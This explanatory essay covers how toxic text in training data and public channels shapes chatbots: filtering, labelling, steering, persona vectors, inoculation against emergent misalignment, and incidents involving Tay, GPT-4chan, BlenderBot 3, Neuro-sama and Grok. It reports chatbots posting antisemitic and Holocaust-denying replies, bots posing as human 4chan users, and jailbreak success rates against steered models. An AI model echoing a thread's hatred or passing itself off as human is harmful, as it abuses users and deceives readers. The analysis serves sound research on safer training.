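A detoxified model learns to avoid dialect and the names of minority groups as well as insults, so its users may have to change how they write to be understood. Xu and colleagues trace this problem to the toxicity labels. Labellers who don't know a dialect often mistake it for abuse, and much real abuse mentions minority groups by name.

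Deas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in mainstream English. A developer might therefore want a model that understands African American English without writing in it, but a model can't learn to understand text that a filter has removed.

Filters can also remove text about minorities, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters on web sentences. A blocklist of sexual terms flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These rates cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so the rates for web text in general are lower.

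Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The filters' overall error rate could be different, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed, and two people can't represent the range of opinion about what is harmful.

### Smaller cuts

Most filters delete whole documents, so one insult can get a long, useful thread removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, and found that filtering tokens reduced medical ability as much as filtering documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The method worked better in larger models.

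In a chat log, a developer could similarly exclude an insult from the loss but keep it as context for the replies.

Success with medicine may not carry over to toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text about biological threats left models without that knowledge even after attempts to restore it. In other experiments, filtering out toxic text had no such lasting effect. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that scientific knowledge depends on precise facts that a model can't easily guess, whereas toxicity is a tendency that needs little information. This seems plausible, since a model that has never seen a particular insult can still make one from ordinary words.

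Removal also leaves less text to train on. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) tests whether developers with very large computing budgets need to filter at all, given that larger models need more data. The paper covers low-quality text in general, though, and spam may do less harm than abuse.

### Labelling toxic text

Labelling lets the developer keep toxic text and tell the model what kind of text it is. In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023), Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues split their training data into 2,000-token samples and scored each for toxicity with Perspective. They put a toxic label in front of most samples scoring at least 0.5 and a non-toxic label in front of many samples scoring below 0.1.

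The researchers tried two kinds of label. MEDA added a number, such as "toxicity: 0.1", while INST added words, such as "This is a non-toxic post." INST left about 65% of samples unlabelled, so the model also learned to handle ordinary text. After training, the researchers put the non-toxic label in front of the prompt.

INST was compared with filtering, which replaced the toxic samples with non-toxic ones to keep the amount of text the same. On average across four models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced the toxicity probability by 17%, while INST reduced it by 61%, to 0.14, with no loss on general benchmarks. In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, filtering reduced it by about 20% and INST by about 70%.

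Most of this benefit depended on including the label in the prompt. This is consistent with viewing a model as a mixture of sources, because the label is a strong cue for the less toxic part of the training text.

Labelling text with a rough toxicity category worked better than labelling it with an exact score. MEDA gave every labelled sample either 0.1 or 0.5, and this reduced the toxicity probability by 36% in one small model. Using Perspective's exact scores reduced it by only 7%, possibly because the model saw each score too rarely to learn what it meant.

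Longpre and colleagues' filtered models may have become worse at detecting toxicity partly because filtering left them with less text. Prabhumoye and colleagues' filtered models, which were trained with replacement text, became slightly better at detecting biased or offensive posts. When the researchers deleted 2.5% of documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%. Losing text may matter as much as losing toxic text, but the inverse filter's results are evidence against this, and the experiments differ in too many respects to settle the question.

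Labelling requires the developer to score the entire training set, and it lets anyone who can write the prompt use the toxic label to get toxic text. It also preserves the classifier's bias. If Perspective rates a friendly message in African-American English as toxic, the message stays in the training data, but prompting with the non-toxic label will steer the model away from writing like it. Xu and colleagues expected the same bias in other methods that control a model's output.

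A developer could also label text with its source, such as the name of a forum. A kind message and a cruel one from the same forum would get the same label, so the label would indicate a message's register but not whether it is hostile.

### Adding 4chan text on purpose

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether including toxic text in pretraining makes toxicity easier to suppress later. The researchers trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on C4 plus posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which made up 0% to 25% of the data in steps of 5 points. They kept the amount of C4 text the same, so adding 4chan text raised the total from 20.1 billion tokens to as many as 25.7 billion. They trained each version twice, with different random seeds.

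The 4chan text did little harm to general ability. In a separate comparison that kept the total amount of text fixed, scores on the MMLU exam rose from 31.2% without 4chan to 32.8% with 20%, then fell to 31.4% with 25%. The models also became better at recognising toxic statements, as Longpre and colleagues had found with their inverse filter.

Li and colleagues then used activation steering on the model's attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. They chose the 30 heads, out of 384, whose activations best separated toxic from harmless text. While the model wrote, they shifted these activations away from toxicity at one of three strengths.

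They gave the models 3,000 prompts each from *RealToxicityPrompts* and ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about 13 demographic groups. Perspective scored the outputs, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The loss measures how badly each model predicts ordinary web text:

| Pretraining text | Steering | ToxiGen | *RealToxicityPrompts* | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
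| Clean | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model. Weak steering reversed the order, lowering the 4chan model's ToxiGen score from 49.50 to 16.25 and the clean model's from 41.40 to 36.30. Even a prompt asking for respectful language brought the 4chan model down to 29.07, below the clean model's 32.12 with the same prompt.

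### The entanglement argument

Li and colleagues' explanation starts from the limited space inside a model. A model has to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. They define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, taken over all other features j

Here vᵢ is the unit vector for feature i's direction. An entanglement of 0 means that two features don't overlap, and 1 means that they lie along the same line.

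Overlap makes steering imprecise. Suppose the developer subtracts a toxicity direction d from the activations h with strength α. The effect on another feature, with direction v, is

(h − αd) · v = h · v − α(d · v)

If the two directions overlap by 0.8, a shift of 10 away from toxicity also moves the other feature by 8, compared with 4 if they overlap by 0.4. When the other feature is useful, such as informal grammar, less overlap means less damage to the model's writing.

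Li and colleagues think features that are rare in training get directions that overlap heavily with those of other features. They tested this in a tiny model with 12 features and 4 dimensions. The smallest possible average overlap, or entanglement, in such a model is √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)) ≈ 0.43, so some was unavoidable. When they gave the model more examples of a rare feature, that feature's entanglement fell sharply towards about 0.8, the level of the other features.

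The evidence from the larger models is less direct, because Li and colleagues didn't measure entanglement in them. They trained simple classifiers on each attention head's activations to tell toxic statements from harmless ones. Average accuracy was only about 0.7 to 1.2 points higher in the model with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. But more of the 4chan model's heads reached high accuracy, and steering uses only the most accurate heads.

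### How far the 4chan result goes

Strong steering damages the model's language. For the model trained with 10% 4chan text, it raised the loss from 2.62 to 3.23, or perplexity from about 14 to 25. Weak steering barely changed the loss.

A fair comparison therefore has to consider both toxicity and loss. On ToxiGen, the 4chan model with weak steering had lower toxicity and much lower loss than the clean model with strong steering. On RealToxicityPrompts, the advantage was smaller. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a toxicity score of 14.28 and a loss of 2.85, while with strong steering, the clean model had a score of 13.33 and a loss of 2.88. The two are about equally good at that level, so the benefit of 4chan text depends on the test and on how much toxicity the developer needs to remove.

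Adding more than 10% 4chan text made the steered models more toxic again, though still less toxic than the clean model under the same steering. The researchers don't know why, and they advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

Most developers rely on post-training rather than steering, so Li and colleagues also tested post-training. After fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the models differed little on ToxiGen. The clean model scored 39.27 and the one with 10% 4chan text scored 37.62. After direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse replies, they scored 38.86 and 27.45. This suggests that the benefit extends beyond steering but depends on the post-training method.

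The researchers also report better results than with labels. However, they say their version of MEDA used the exact Perspective score, the variant that Prabhumoye and colleagues had found much less effective.

The models were also very small by current standards, and Li and colleagues call 25% 4chan text an exaggeration and don't recommend it. Most Reddit text is far less hostile than this 4chan board. The results therefore don't show how much Reddit text a large developer should keep.

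Relying on steering is also a safety problem, because anyone who can download the model can turn the steering off, and without it the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean one. Steering did make both models harder to trick into harmful replies. Without steering, deliberately built attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference of only 15 prompts out of 200.

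This result doesn't conflict with the moderation-bot experiment, in which Cima and colleagues fine-tuned a finished assistant on Reddit replies. Li and colleagues added hostile text much earlier in training and then suppressed its effects, so their study gives no reason to fine-tune a chatbot on hostile posts.

### Screening for attitudes

Toxicity classifiers often miss polite hostility, such as the invented message about excluding players from a certain country. A developer might catch more of it by looking for the attitude behind the words, possibly with persona vectors. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on post-training, describes a persona vector as a direction in a model's activations associated with a character trait.

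To find the direction, a developer needs only a description of the trait, such as malice. An automated process produces contrasting examples, and the vector is the difference between the average activations:

d = (average h with the trait) − (average h without the trait)

Besides steering or monitoring a model with this vector, developers could in principle use it to screen a chat log, by processing each message with the model and measuring how far its activations point along d:

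score = (h · d) / |d|

A person would then review the high-scoring messages. With a good vector for malice, the polite message about excluding players should score higher than "lol u threw that so hard, go again?", even though the second looks ruder.

Nadaf found some overlap between the directions for persona and for writing style, so casual messages might score slightly too high. Vetter and colleagues selected web documents by a similar method, but training on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned. A high score may therefore reflect a message's topic rather than its effect on a model trained on it.

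### Keeping the style but not the conduct

Screening doesn't help when the style and the bad conduct are in the same messages. For example, members of a fitness forum might write in a funny, distinctive way and also give dangerous medical advice. A developer who wants only the humour can't delete the messages with dangerous advice, because that would remove most of the jokes too.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to separate the two before post-training. They added a new token to the vocabulary of Nemotron 3 Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, and taught the model its meaning with 300 million tokens of machine-written documents. The documents described AI systems that behave badly in a "quarantine" mode marked by the token and behave well everywhere else.

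After teaching the model to hold conversations, the researchers fine-tuned it on 18,447 conversations containing risky financial, medical or sports advice, with a system prompt saying that the model was in quarantine mode. Depending on the version of the data, the advice was in German, capital letters, Shakespearean English or verse. The researchers then removed the quarantine token from the prompt and tested whether the model kept the style without the misconduct.

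The documents substantially reduced misalignment. With the broadest set, the model gave misaligned answers to 21% of questions like those in the training data, compared with 49% for a model trained with the same system prompts but without the documents. On unrelated tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. The writing styles still carried over to new subjects, though how often depended on the style.

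Documents about other kinds of misconduct by AI systems, such as deception or helping malicious users, also reduced risky advice. The same system prompts didn't help without the documents, so the model must have learned from the documents what quarantine mode meant.

But a simpler method, called inoculation prompting, worked better. The researchers fine-tuned another copy with system prompts that explicitly told it to give harmful advice, then tested it without those prompts. This reduced risky advice further, preserved the styles better, and prevented broader misalignment about as well.

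The quarantine was also incomplete, because prompts that resembled the training prompts brought back some of the misconduct even without the token. The method also didn't work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. The incomplete quarantine would be a particular problem for a chatbot in a busy gaming channel, which would constantly receive messages resembling its training data.

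Shakespearean English is also easier to separate from bad advice than many community styles would be. O'Brien and colleagues added their styles to existing advice, whereas in some forums mocking people is part of the style.

### Building a persona from the start

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) counts someone who writes formally at work and casually with friends as having one persona, provided their values stay the same. On this view, a chatbot could use gamers' slang without adopting their hostility.

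The researchers started with 500 billion tokens from Dolma 3. A classifier rated each document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and about 5.5% of the tokens came from documents rated 3 or higher. The researchers kept these documents and had another model write a short first-person comment for each one, based on a written set of values. They also added comments to an equal amount of harmless text, so that the comments wouldn't appear only beside harmful material.

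In a forum thread, the comment would follow some of the posts and respond to what came before. After "uninstall, nobody wants you on this team", it might say that the writer is humiliating a teammate and that criticism should be about the game. The special token that marks the change of speaker also marks the assistant in later conversations. The comments averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.55% of the training text.

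The timing of the comments mattered. Minder and colleagues trained one 3-billion-parameter model on comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only near the end. All the models then had the same post-training. The model with early comments followed the written values more closely and made safer choices in moral dilemmas that the training hadn't covered. Adding the comments late didn't improve choices in those dilemmas.

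Late comments helped the model resist attempts to trick it into harmful replies more than early ones did. Both models resisted these attempts better than a model that had learned nothing from the harmful documents, so adding comments was more effective than removal here.

On the dilemmas, the advantage of early comments grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model, trained on 100 billion tokens, to 19 points in the larger one. This is encouraging, but two models are too few to show that the trend will continue, and both are far smaller than current commercial models. The models also chose between fixed options in the benchmarks, so a good score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in a long conversation.

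Post-training still had to attach the new persona to the assistant, and the benefits shrank when the post-training replies didn't match that persona. This could be a problem for community chatbots, because replies from a Discord log would rarely sound like the careful comments from pretraining. Minder and colleagues didn't test whether a model with such a persona would keep its values after learning to talk like a Discord regular.

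## Chatbots that talk and learn in public channels

Careful training doesn't settle how a chatbot will behave once it joins a public channel. Microsoft's chatbot Tay was posting offensive tweets within a day of its launch in 2016, and people often explain such cases by saying that the bot learned from the internet. That can mean at least four things:

| Route | What the crowd affects | How the developer can reverse it |
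|---|---|---|
| Past logs | The model's parameters, before release | Train again without the logs |
| Retraining | The parameters, after release, through the bot's own conversations and ratings | Restore an earlier version |
| Context | The text the model receives along with the current message | Remove the messages |
| Instructions | Nothing directly, but the instructions can tell the bot to copy the crowd | Edit the instructions |

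Chatbots can learn from past logs, as the Korean chatbot Iruda did from people's private messages. They can also be retrained, as when OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings before the GPT-4o rollback.

Suppose a bot in a game stream's chat calls a newcomer an idiot. The developer could ask it the same question in an empty channel. If it now answers politely, the insult depended on the earlier messages in its context. If it is still rude, the developer could remove its instructions and ask again. If it is rude even then, the rudeness must come from the model's parameters, and testing an older copy of the model would show whether it was there before release. Two of these causes can also act together, in which case removing either one may stop the insults. Outsiders can rarely run these tests, so they depend on what the developer discloses.

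A bot can also seem to learn without any training. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3 wrote short notes about what people told it, such as that someone had a black cat, and could look them up later (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *BlenderBot 3*). The notes became part of its context, but its parameters stayed the same.

### Tay and the missing explanation

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on Wednesday, 23 March 2016. By Friday, Microsoft's head of research, Peter Lee, was "deeply sorry" for the bot's offensive tweets, according to *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016).

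Microsoft had planned for Tay to learn from users. Tay's website included the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). But this promise about the product doesn't establish that users' messages changed the model during its first day.

People produced some of the offensive tweets by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016). To repeat a message, a chatbot only needs to have it in its context. Other offensive tweets were not repetitions, and their origin is unclear. PCWorld reported at the time that many people believed Tay also absorbed the phrases it repeated and used them again later, which would require retraining or some kind of memory. Lee blamed a coordinated attack on a vulnerability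 but didn't explain how the attack worked.

Context probably accounts for some of Tay's tweets, and nobody outside Microsoft can say how much the bot learned. This evidence doesn't establish the popular claim that users taught Tay to be racist in a day.

Microsoft had also tested the bot. According to Neowin, Lee described filters, stress tests and studies with varied groups of users, and the company already had experience with XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot with 40 million users. Despite these precautions, Microsoft missed the bot's vulnerability to a coordinated attack, which a study of individual volunteers might never reveal.

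### GPT-4chan and its defenders

GPT-4chan's training on past logs is much better documented. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on about three and a half years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. His dataset held over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*. Li, Chen and colleagues later drew on the same board for their pretraining experiment. In *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022), Vice judged Kilcher's model to be as vile as its training text.

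Kilcher then released nine copies of the bot onto the board. They posted about 15,000 times in 24 hours, which he said was more than 10% of that day's posts (*The worst AI ever*, a repost of Vice's report). On average, each copy posted every 52 seconds.

The GPT-4chan bots' toxic posts may have come from their context as well as their training. The bots were replying to live 4chan threads, and the same hostile text could have drawn similar posts from the original GPT-J. Giving both models the same ordinary prompts would isolate the effect of training. Gehman and colleagues' results from training GPT-2 on toxic documents suggest that GPT-4chan would be the more toxic of the two.

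Critics objected to different parts of the project. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher, objected to letting anyone download the model but saw nothing wrong with building and testing a 4chan model, according to The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, where Kilcher had shared the model, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate". Hugging Face restricted access after more than 1,000 downloads (Fortune, 2022). On 21 June 2022, Percy Liang and Rob Reich of Stanford circulated a statement condemning the bot's deployment, which hundreds of researchers and developers signed (The Gradient, 2022).

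Kilcher described the release as a "prank and light-hearted trolling", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. He also said he had twice asked a critic for a concrete instance of harm. That is a fair question about the board itself, where readers already expected abuse and 15,000 more abusive posts may have changed little. But nobody measured the effect on readers, so the lack of a named victim is weak evidence that the posts did no harm. The question also doesn't address the objection about downloads, which is that other people could run the model on sites whose members don't expect abuse.

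Kilcher added that the model was "significantly better" at giving truthful replies, which Fortune contrasted with language models' tendency to repeat popular misconceptions. A model trained on a highly distrustful board might do well on a test for such misconceptions by rejecting whatever most people believe, even if it had no more factual knowledge than GPT-J.

### Who talked to BlenderBot 3

Meta put BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that could search the web, on a public website on 5 August 2022. Its largest version had 175 billion parameters and was built on OPT, whose pretraining data included Reddit. Shuster and colleagues planned to train it on users' conversations in large batches. They state that the model was "not updated online", meaning that it did not learn from each conversation as it happened.

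Within days, journalists reported offensive replies, including antisemitic remarks, and Meta's Joelle Pineau called them painful to see (ABC 17 News' *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive*). Users' messages weren't changing the model's parameters, so people who talked to the bot that weekend could affect its replies only through context. The offensive content could also have come from its earlier training or the web pages it retrieved.

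Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, analysed 227,637 of the conversations that followed. They called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. Crowdworkers then rated a sample of messages from both groups:

| Measure | Ordinary conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
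| Number of conversations | 167,509 | 60,128 |
| Users' messages rated good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Bot's replies rated good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Users' messages rated inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot's replies rated inappropriate | 0.59% | 2.4% |

The bot was about four times as likely to write something inappropriate in an adversarial conversation, though still far less likely than the people it was talking to. The model was the same in both columns, which points to context. (Some of the gap may come from the definition, if the flagged messages include the bot's own.)

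Users flagged only 0.1% of the bot's replies as inappropriate, whereas crowdworkers rated 1.1% as inappropriate. Most users never press a feedback button, and those who deliberately provoke a bot into an insult have little reason to report it.

Publicity also changed how people used the bot. Before the launch, Meta had recruited a few users through a small advertising campaign, and their conversations were much less adversarial. After the press coverage, many people wanted to discuss divisive politics or Meta and its chief executive. A small trial may therefore reveal little about how a bot will cope with a widely publicized launch. Users had to promise not to provoke offensive statements on purpose (Meta AI, 2022), but the table suggests that such promises are not very effective.

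### What the bot could learn from its users

Xu and colleagues then trained a smaller BlenderBot, with 3 billion parameters, on different parts of these conversations. A reward model judged what share of each version's replies were good:

| Training data from the public conversations | Replies judged good |
|---|---|
| None | 82.9% |
| All users' messages | 79.0% |
| All the bot's replies | 84.2% |
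| Replies that users had marked good or bad | 85.1% |
| Replies that the reward model had marked good or bad | 90.4% |
| The same, followed by a second round with new replies | 94.5% |

Imitating users made the bot worse. Many of their messages were poor, but even polite ones can be wrong to imitate, since somebody who asks a bot for advice doesn't want it to ask for advice in return. Xu and colleagues contrast this with LIGHT, a text adventure in which people and bots both play characters, where learning from the human side helped a great deal. This fits the earlier suggestion that the effect of a message depends on whether it appears in the user's turn or the assistant's.

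To learn from replies marked bad without training the bot to imitate them, the researchers used a method called Cringe loss. At each token of a bad reply, the method samples an alternative from the tokens to which the model assigns high probability, then trains the model to prefer that alternative over the original.

The last two rows make the method look better than it is, because the reward model that scored the replies had also labelled the training data. In a more independent test of the full-sized model, crowdworkers rated 85.3% of the original bot's replies good, compared with 94.4% after three rounds of training. But those replies came from conversations that Meta had judged safe, so the improvement doesn't show that the new version could handle trolls.

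Learning from good and bad replies did not make the smaller model safer. In the most adversarial conversations, its share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Training it to give one stock response to unsafe messages raised that share to 99.4%, but the bot then changed the subject in harmless conversations too, and only 39.7% of its replies counted as good. Varying the stock response and adding examples of when not to use it raised the share of good replies to 90.4%, while 99.6% were safe. The classifier that measured safety had also picked out the unsafe training examples, so the true share of safe replies may be lower.

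### Telling helpers from trolls

Meta said in its launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), that it had developed algorithms to separate helpful responses from harmful examples. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) describe the work behind this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*. They studied how to teach a classifier to recognise unsafe messages when some of the people labelling them are lying, which is a narrower task than training a chatbot.

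The researchers took real messages with reliable labels and divided them among invented users, about ten messages each. Half the users were helpers, who labelled every message correctly. The other half were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time in the main test. The training set had only 200 messages.

To find the trolls, the software splits the messages into several parts, sets one aside, and trains a checking model on the rest. The model then predicts the labels for the part set aside. The software repeats this for each part, so that every message has a prediction to compare with its user's label. A disagreement could mean that the user lied or that the model was wrong. The user's other messages help to decide which, because trolls tend to lie repeatedly.

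One version of the method combines the two kinds of evidence in a score:

score(x) = α f(x) + (1 − α) g(x)

Here f(x) is the probability that the checking model assigns to the user's label for message x, g(x) is the average of that probability over the user's other messages, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose α is 0.5 and two users submit the same label for a message, to which the checking model assigns 0.55. The score is about 0.73 for a user whose other labels average 0.9 and about 0.38 for one whose other labels average 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the software would keep the first user's label and discard the second's.

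These are the classifier's error rates on clean test messages. "Gaslighting trolls" are users who write only unsafe messages, in subtle language, and label them all as safe:

| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Gaslighting trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust everyone | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious messages | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious messages | 5% | 12% | 28% |
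| Combined score | 4% | 15% | 30% |
| Remove exactly the trolls' false labels | 4% | 8% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing both users and messages cut the error rate from 31% to 12%, close to the 8% possible with perfect knowledge. Removing users alone worked less well because even trolls labelled some messages correctly.

Every method in the table that tried to remove trolls did worse against gaslighting trolls than trusting everyone did. Ju and colleagues suggest that the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle abuse, so the checking model had nothing to compare it with. This gap is serious because a patient group that writes polite hostility and approves of it would look much like these users.

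The researchers also tested the combined score on 527 real messages from BlenderBot 3 conversations, and it was better at identifying poor messages than a method that ignored who had written them. They didn't test whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of learning.

The method requires data on which messages come from the same person. Many of the hobbyists' chat logs no longer contain this information, so anyone filtering trolls out of them would have to judge each line on its own.

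### What is known about Neuro-sama

Neuro-sama is an animated character that plays games on Twitch and uses a language model to talk with viewers. *AI VTuber Neuro-sama Banned From Twitch After Holocaust Denial Comment* (Morrissy, 2023) reports that on 28 December 2022 a viewer asked what it thought of the Holocaust, and it answered "I'm not sure if I believe it". Twitch prohibits Holocaust denial, and in January it banned the channel for two weeks for hateful conduct. Neuro-sama's creator, a programmer known as Vedal, said that Twitch hadn't specified a reason, so the remark is only the likely cause.

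Morrissy attributed the character's controversial statements to "the data fed to her". Vedal instead said in Kotaku's *AI-Controlled VTuber Streams Games On Twitch, Denies Holocaust* (2023) that the character tries to make witty remarks about whatever viewers write. By his account, the statements come mainly from context, combined with a comic persona that could come from instructions, fine-tuning or both.

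Vedal also told Kotaku that the character picks a message to answer from a limited window. Even a small hostile minority can get replies from such a system. If one message in 100 is a provocation and the bot picks at random, the chance that it answers at least one provocation in 200 replies is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Viewers can raise that chance by coordinating to flood the chat.

Little is public about the training data. Vedal said that the model had learned from "a large amount of text on the internet" and that he curated its data by hand to reduce negative biases. He didn't say whether the data included Twitch chat, or whether later versions learned from the character's own streams. His other safeguards were stronger filters and a team of moderators, neither of which changes the model.

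Viewers' impressions can't fill this gap. In *Beyond a Conventional Chatbot*, Hu and Freeman (2026) analysed 1,891 comments from a YouTube fan channel. Some viewers worried about problematic training data, and many saw technical updates as the character growing up. Jessa Lingel, who studied the streams and the fans' Discord server, said that audiences had played "a key role in her social and personality development" (Annenberg School for Communication's *What Makes an AI Livestreamer Seem Real?*). Audiences may well have played that role without any retraining, because their questions determine what the character talks about and their reactions could influence what Vedal changes next.

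### Grok in July 2025

Grok answers people in public threads on X. On 8 July 2025 it posted a series of antisemitic replies, some praising Hitler. Its developer xAI, now SpacexAI, had changed its instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

xAI's own explanation blamed a different change. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model brought back a set of old instructions, as The Post Millennial (2025) quotes the company. They told Grok to "tell it like it is" and to "reflect the tone and context of the post", Dataconomy (2025) reports. xAI said the old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*).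 The update was active for 16 hours.

On this account, Grok's instructions and the thread both shaped what it wrote. If somebody calls Grok into a hateful thread, an instruction to reflect the thread's tone leads it to imitate the hatred. With a different instruction, it could disagree with the same thread.

xAI also said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model. This is reasonable as a statement about what had changed, because the update altered no parameters. X posts were part of Grok's training data, but they can't explain why the trouble began on that particular day. The model still had to be capable of such replies and willing to write them, and another model might have refused under the same instructions. Czopek thought that training had probably contributed, which is compatible with xAI's account of the trigger.

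Before xAI gave its explanation, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, guessed that a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt changes "Band-Aids" (Value The Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*). xAI instead removed the old code and brought the account back on 12 July. It had also begun to block hate speech before Grok posted it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). Because a filter could hide the behaviour whether or not the old instructions had caused it, better behaviour afterwards would not confirm the company's explanation. A decisive test would be to turn the filter off and run the same model on the same threads with and without those instructions.

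### When bots write the next log

Anyone who collects a public channel's log also collects the posts that bots left there, so one bot's output can become another bot's training text. GPT-4chan is a rare case where the machine-written posts could be counted, because Kilcher knew which ones his bot had written. Users took several days to realise that they were talking to a bot, according to AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*. A researcher who downloaded the board afterwards would therefore have had trouble finding all the bot's posts.

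How much this matters depends on how long a period the log covers. The bots wrote over 30,000 posts in two days, about 0.02% of the number in Kilcher's training data (134 million). In a log of only those two days, their posts would be a substantial share. If nine bots together had written 15,000 posts a day for three and a half years, they would have added about 19 million posts, or one-eighth of the combined log.

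The 10% figure is from 2022 and covers one board on one day, and language models have since become far more fluent and widely used, so it can't be used as an estimate of the share on Reddit, X or Discord in 2026. Measuring that share is hard because detectors make mistakes. If 5% of a forum's posts are machine-written and a detector is right 85% of the time on both human and machine-written posts, it will flag 18.5% of all posts, and people will have written more than three-quarters of those. A developer who removed the flagged posts would lose a lot of human writing and still leave some machine-written posts in the data.

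It would be easy to assume that such a loop makes each generation of bots more toxic than the last. Imitation alone wouldn't do that. Let h be the rate of toxic posts among people, b the share of posts that bots write, and tₙ the toxicity rate of the current bots. Suppose the next bots are a times as toxic as the log they learn from:

tₙ₊₁ = a × [(1 − b)h + b tₙ]

If a is 1, each new generation of bots is as toxic as the log it learns from, so the bots' toxicity moves towards the human rate, h, and the influence of an unusually nasty bot fades. But a could exceed 1 if, for example, the developer favours posts with many replies and provocative posts attract more of them. With h at 2% and a at 2, the bots' toxicity settles at 4.5% when they write 10% of the posts, and at 12% when they write 40%. The formula assumes that people don't change how they write. If they answer hostile bots with more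 hostility, h rises, and deleting the bots' posts won't remove the angry replies.

Bot messages are much easier to remove from training data when they are labelled. The BlenderBot conversations that Meta released mark which side wrote each message. The bot wrote 53% of the messages in the part that Xu and colleagues analysed, and another developer can leave them all out with one line of code. Developers can do the same with an ordinary channel log only if the bots' operators identify their accounts and the export keeps the names.

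## Private messages, memorised text and consent

Keeping account names in a log makes bots easier to remove, but it also gives the model more personal details to learn. A model trained on conversations can repeat parts of them word for word to people outside them. In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered passages of GPT-2's training text from the model, including chat text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that early work like this recovered hundreds of passages, some rare and sensitive. That chat was already online because GPT-2 was trained on public pages, but a model trained on private messages could repeat text that only two people had read.

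### Why models memorise some messages

A chat log might contain the messages "see you at the stream tonight" and "call me on" followed by an eight-digit phone number. The first message resembles thousands of others, so a model can predict it fairly well without having stored it. The other messages don't help the model predict the phone number. If each digit is one token, a model that hasn't stored the number can give the right digit a probability of only about 10%. That is a loss of −ln(0.1) ≈ 2.3 per digit, or 18.4 for all eight. Training reduces the loss, and the model can only reduce it here by storing the number. The same is true of unusual names and usernames.

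A model usually doesn't memorise text it sees only once, because each training step changes the parameters only slightly. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025), a survey, reports that models seldom memorise text with few duplicates, and that memorisation rises more than proportionally with the number of copies. The details most at risk are therefore both unpredictable and repeated, such as a phone number in a forum user's signature.

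Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026), in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, compared different kinds of text. They fine-tuned the same small model, Pythia 1.4B, on a million short passages of each kind, going through them once. They counted a passage as memorised if the model reproduced 50 tokens of it exactly:

| Fine-tuning text | Passages memorised |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 0.015% |
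| Books | 0.053% |
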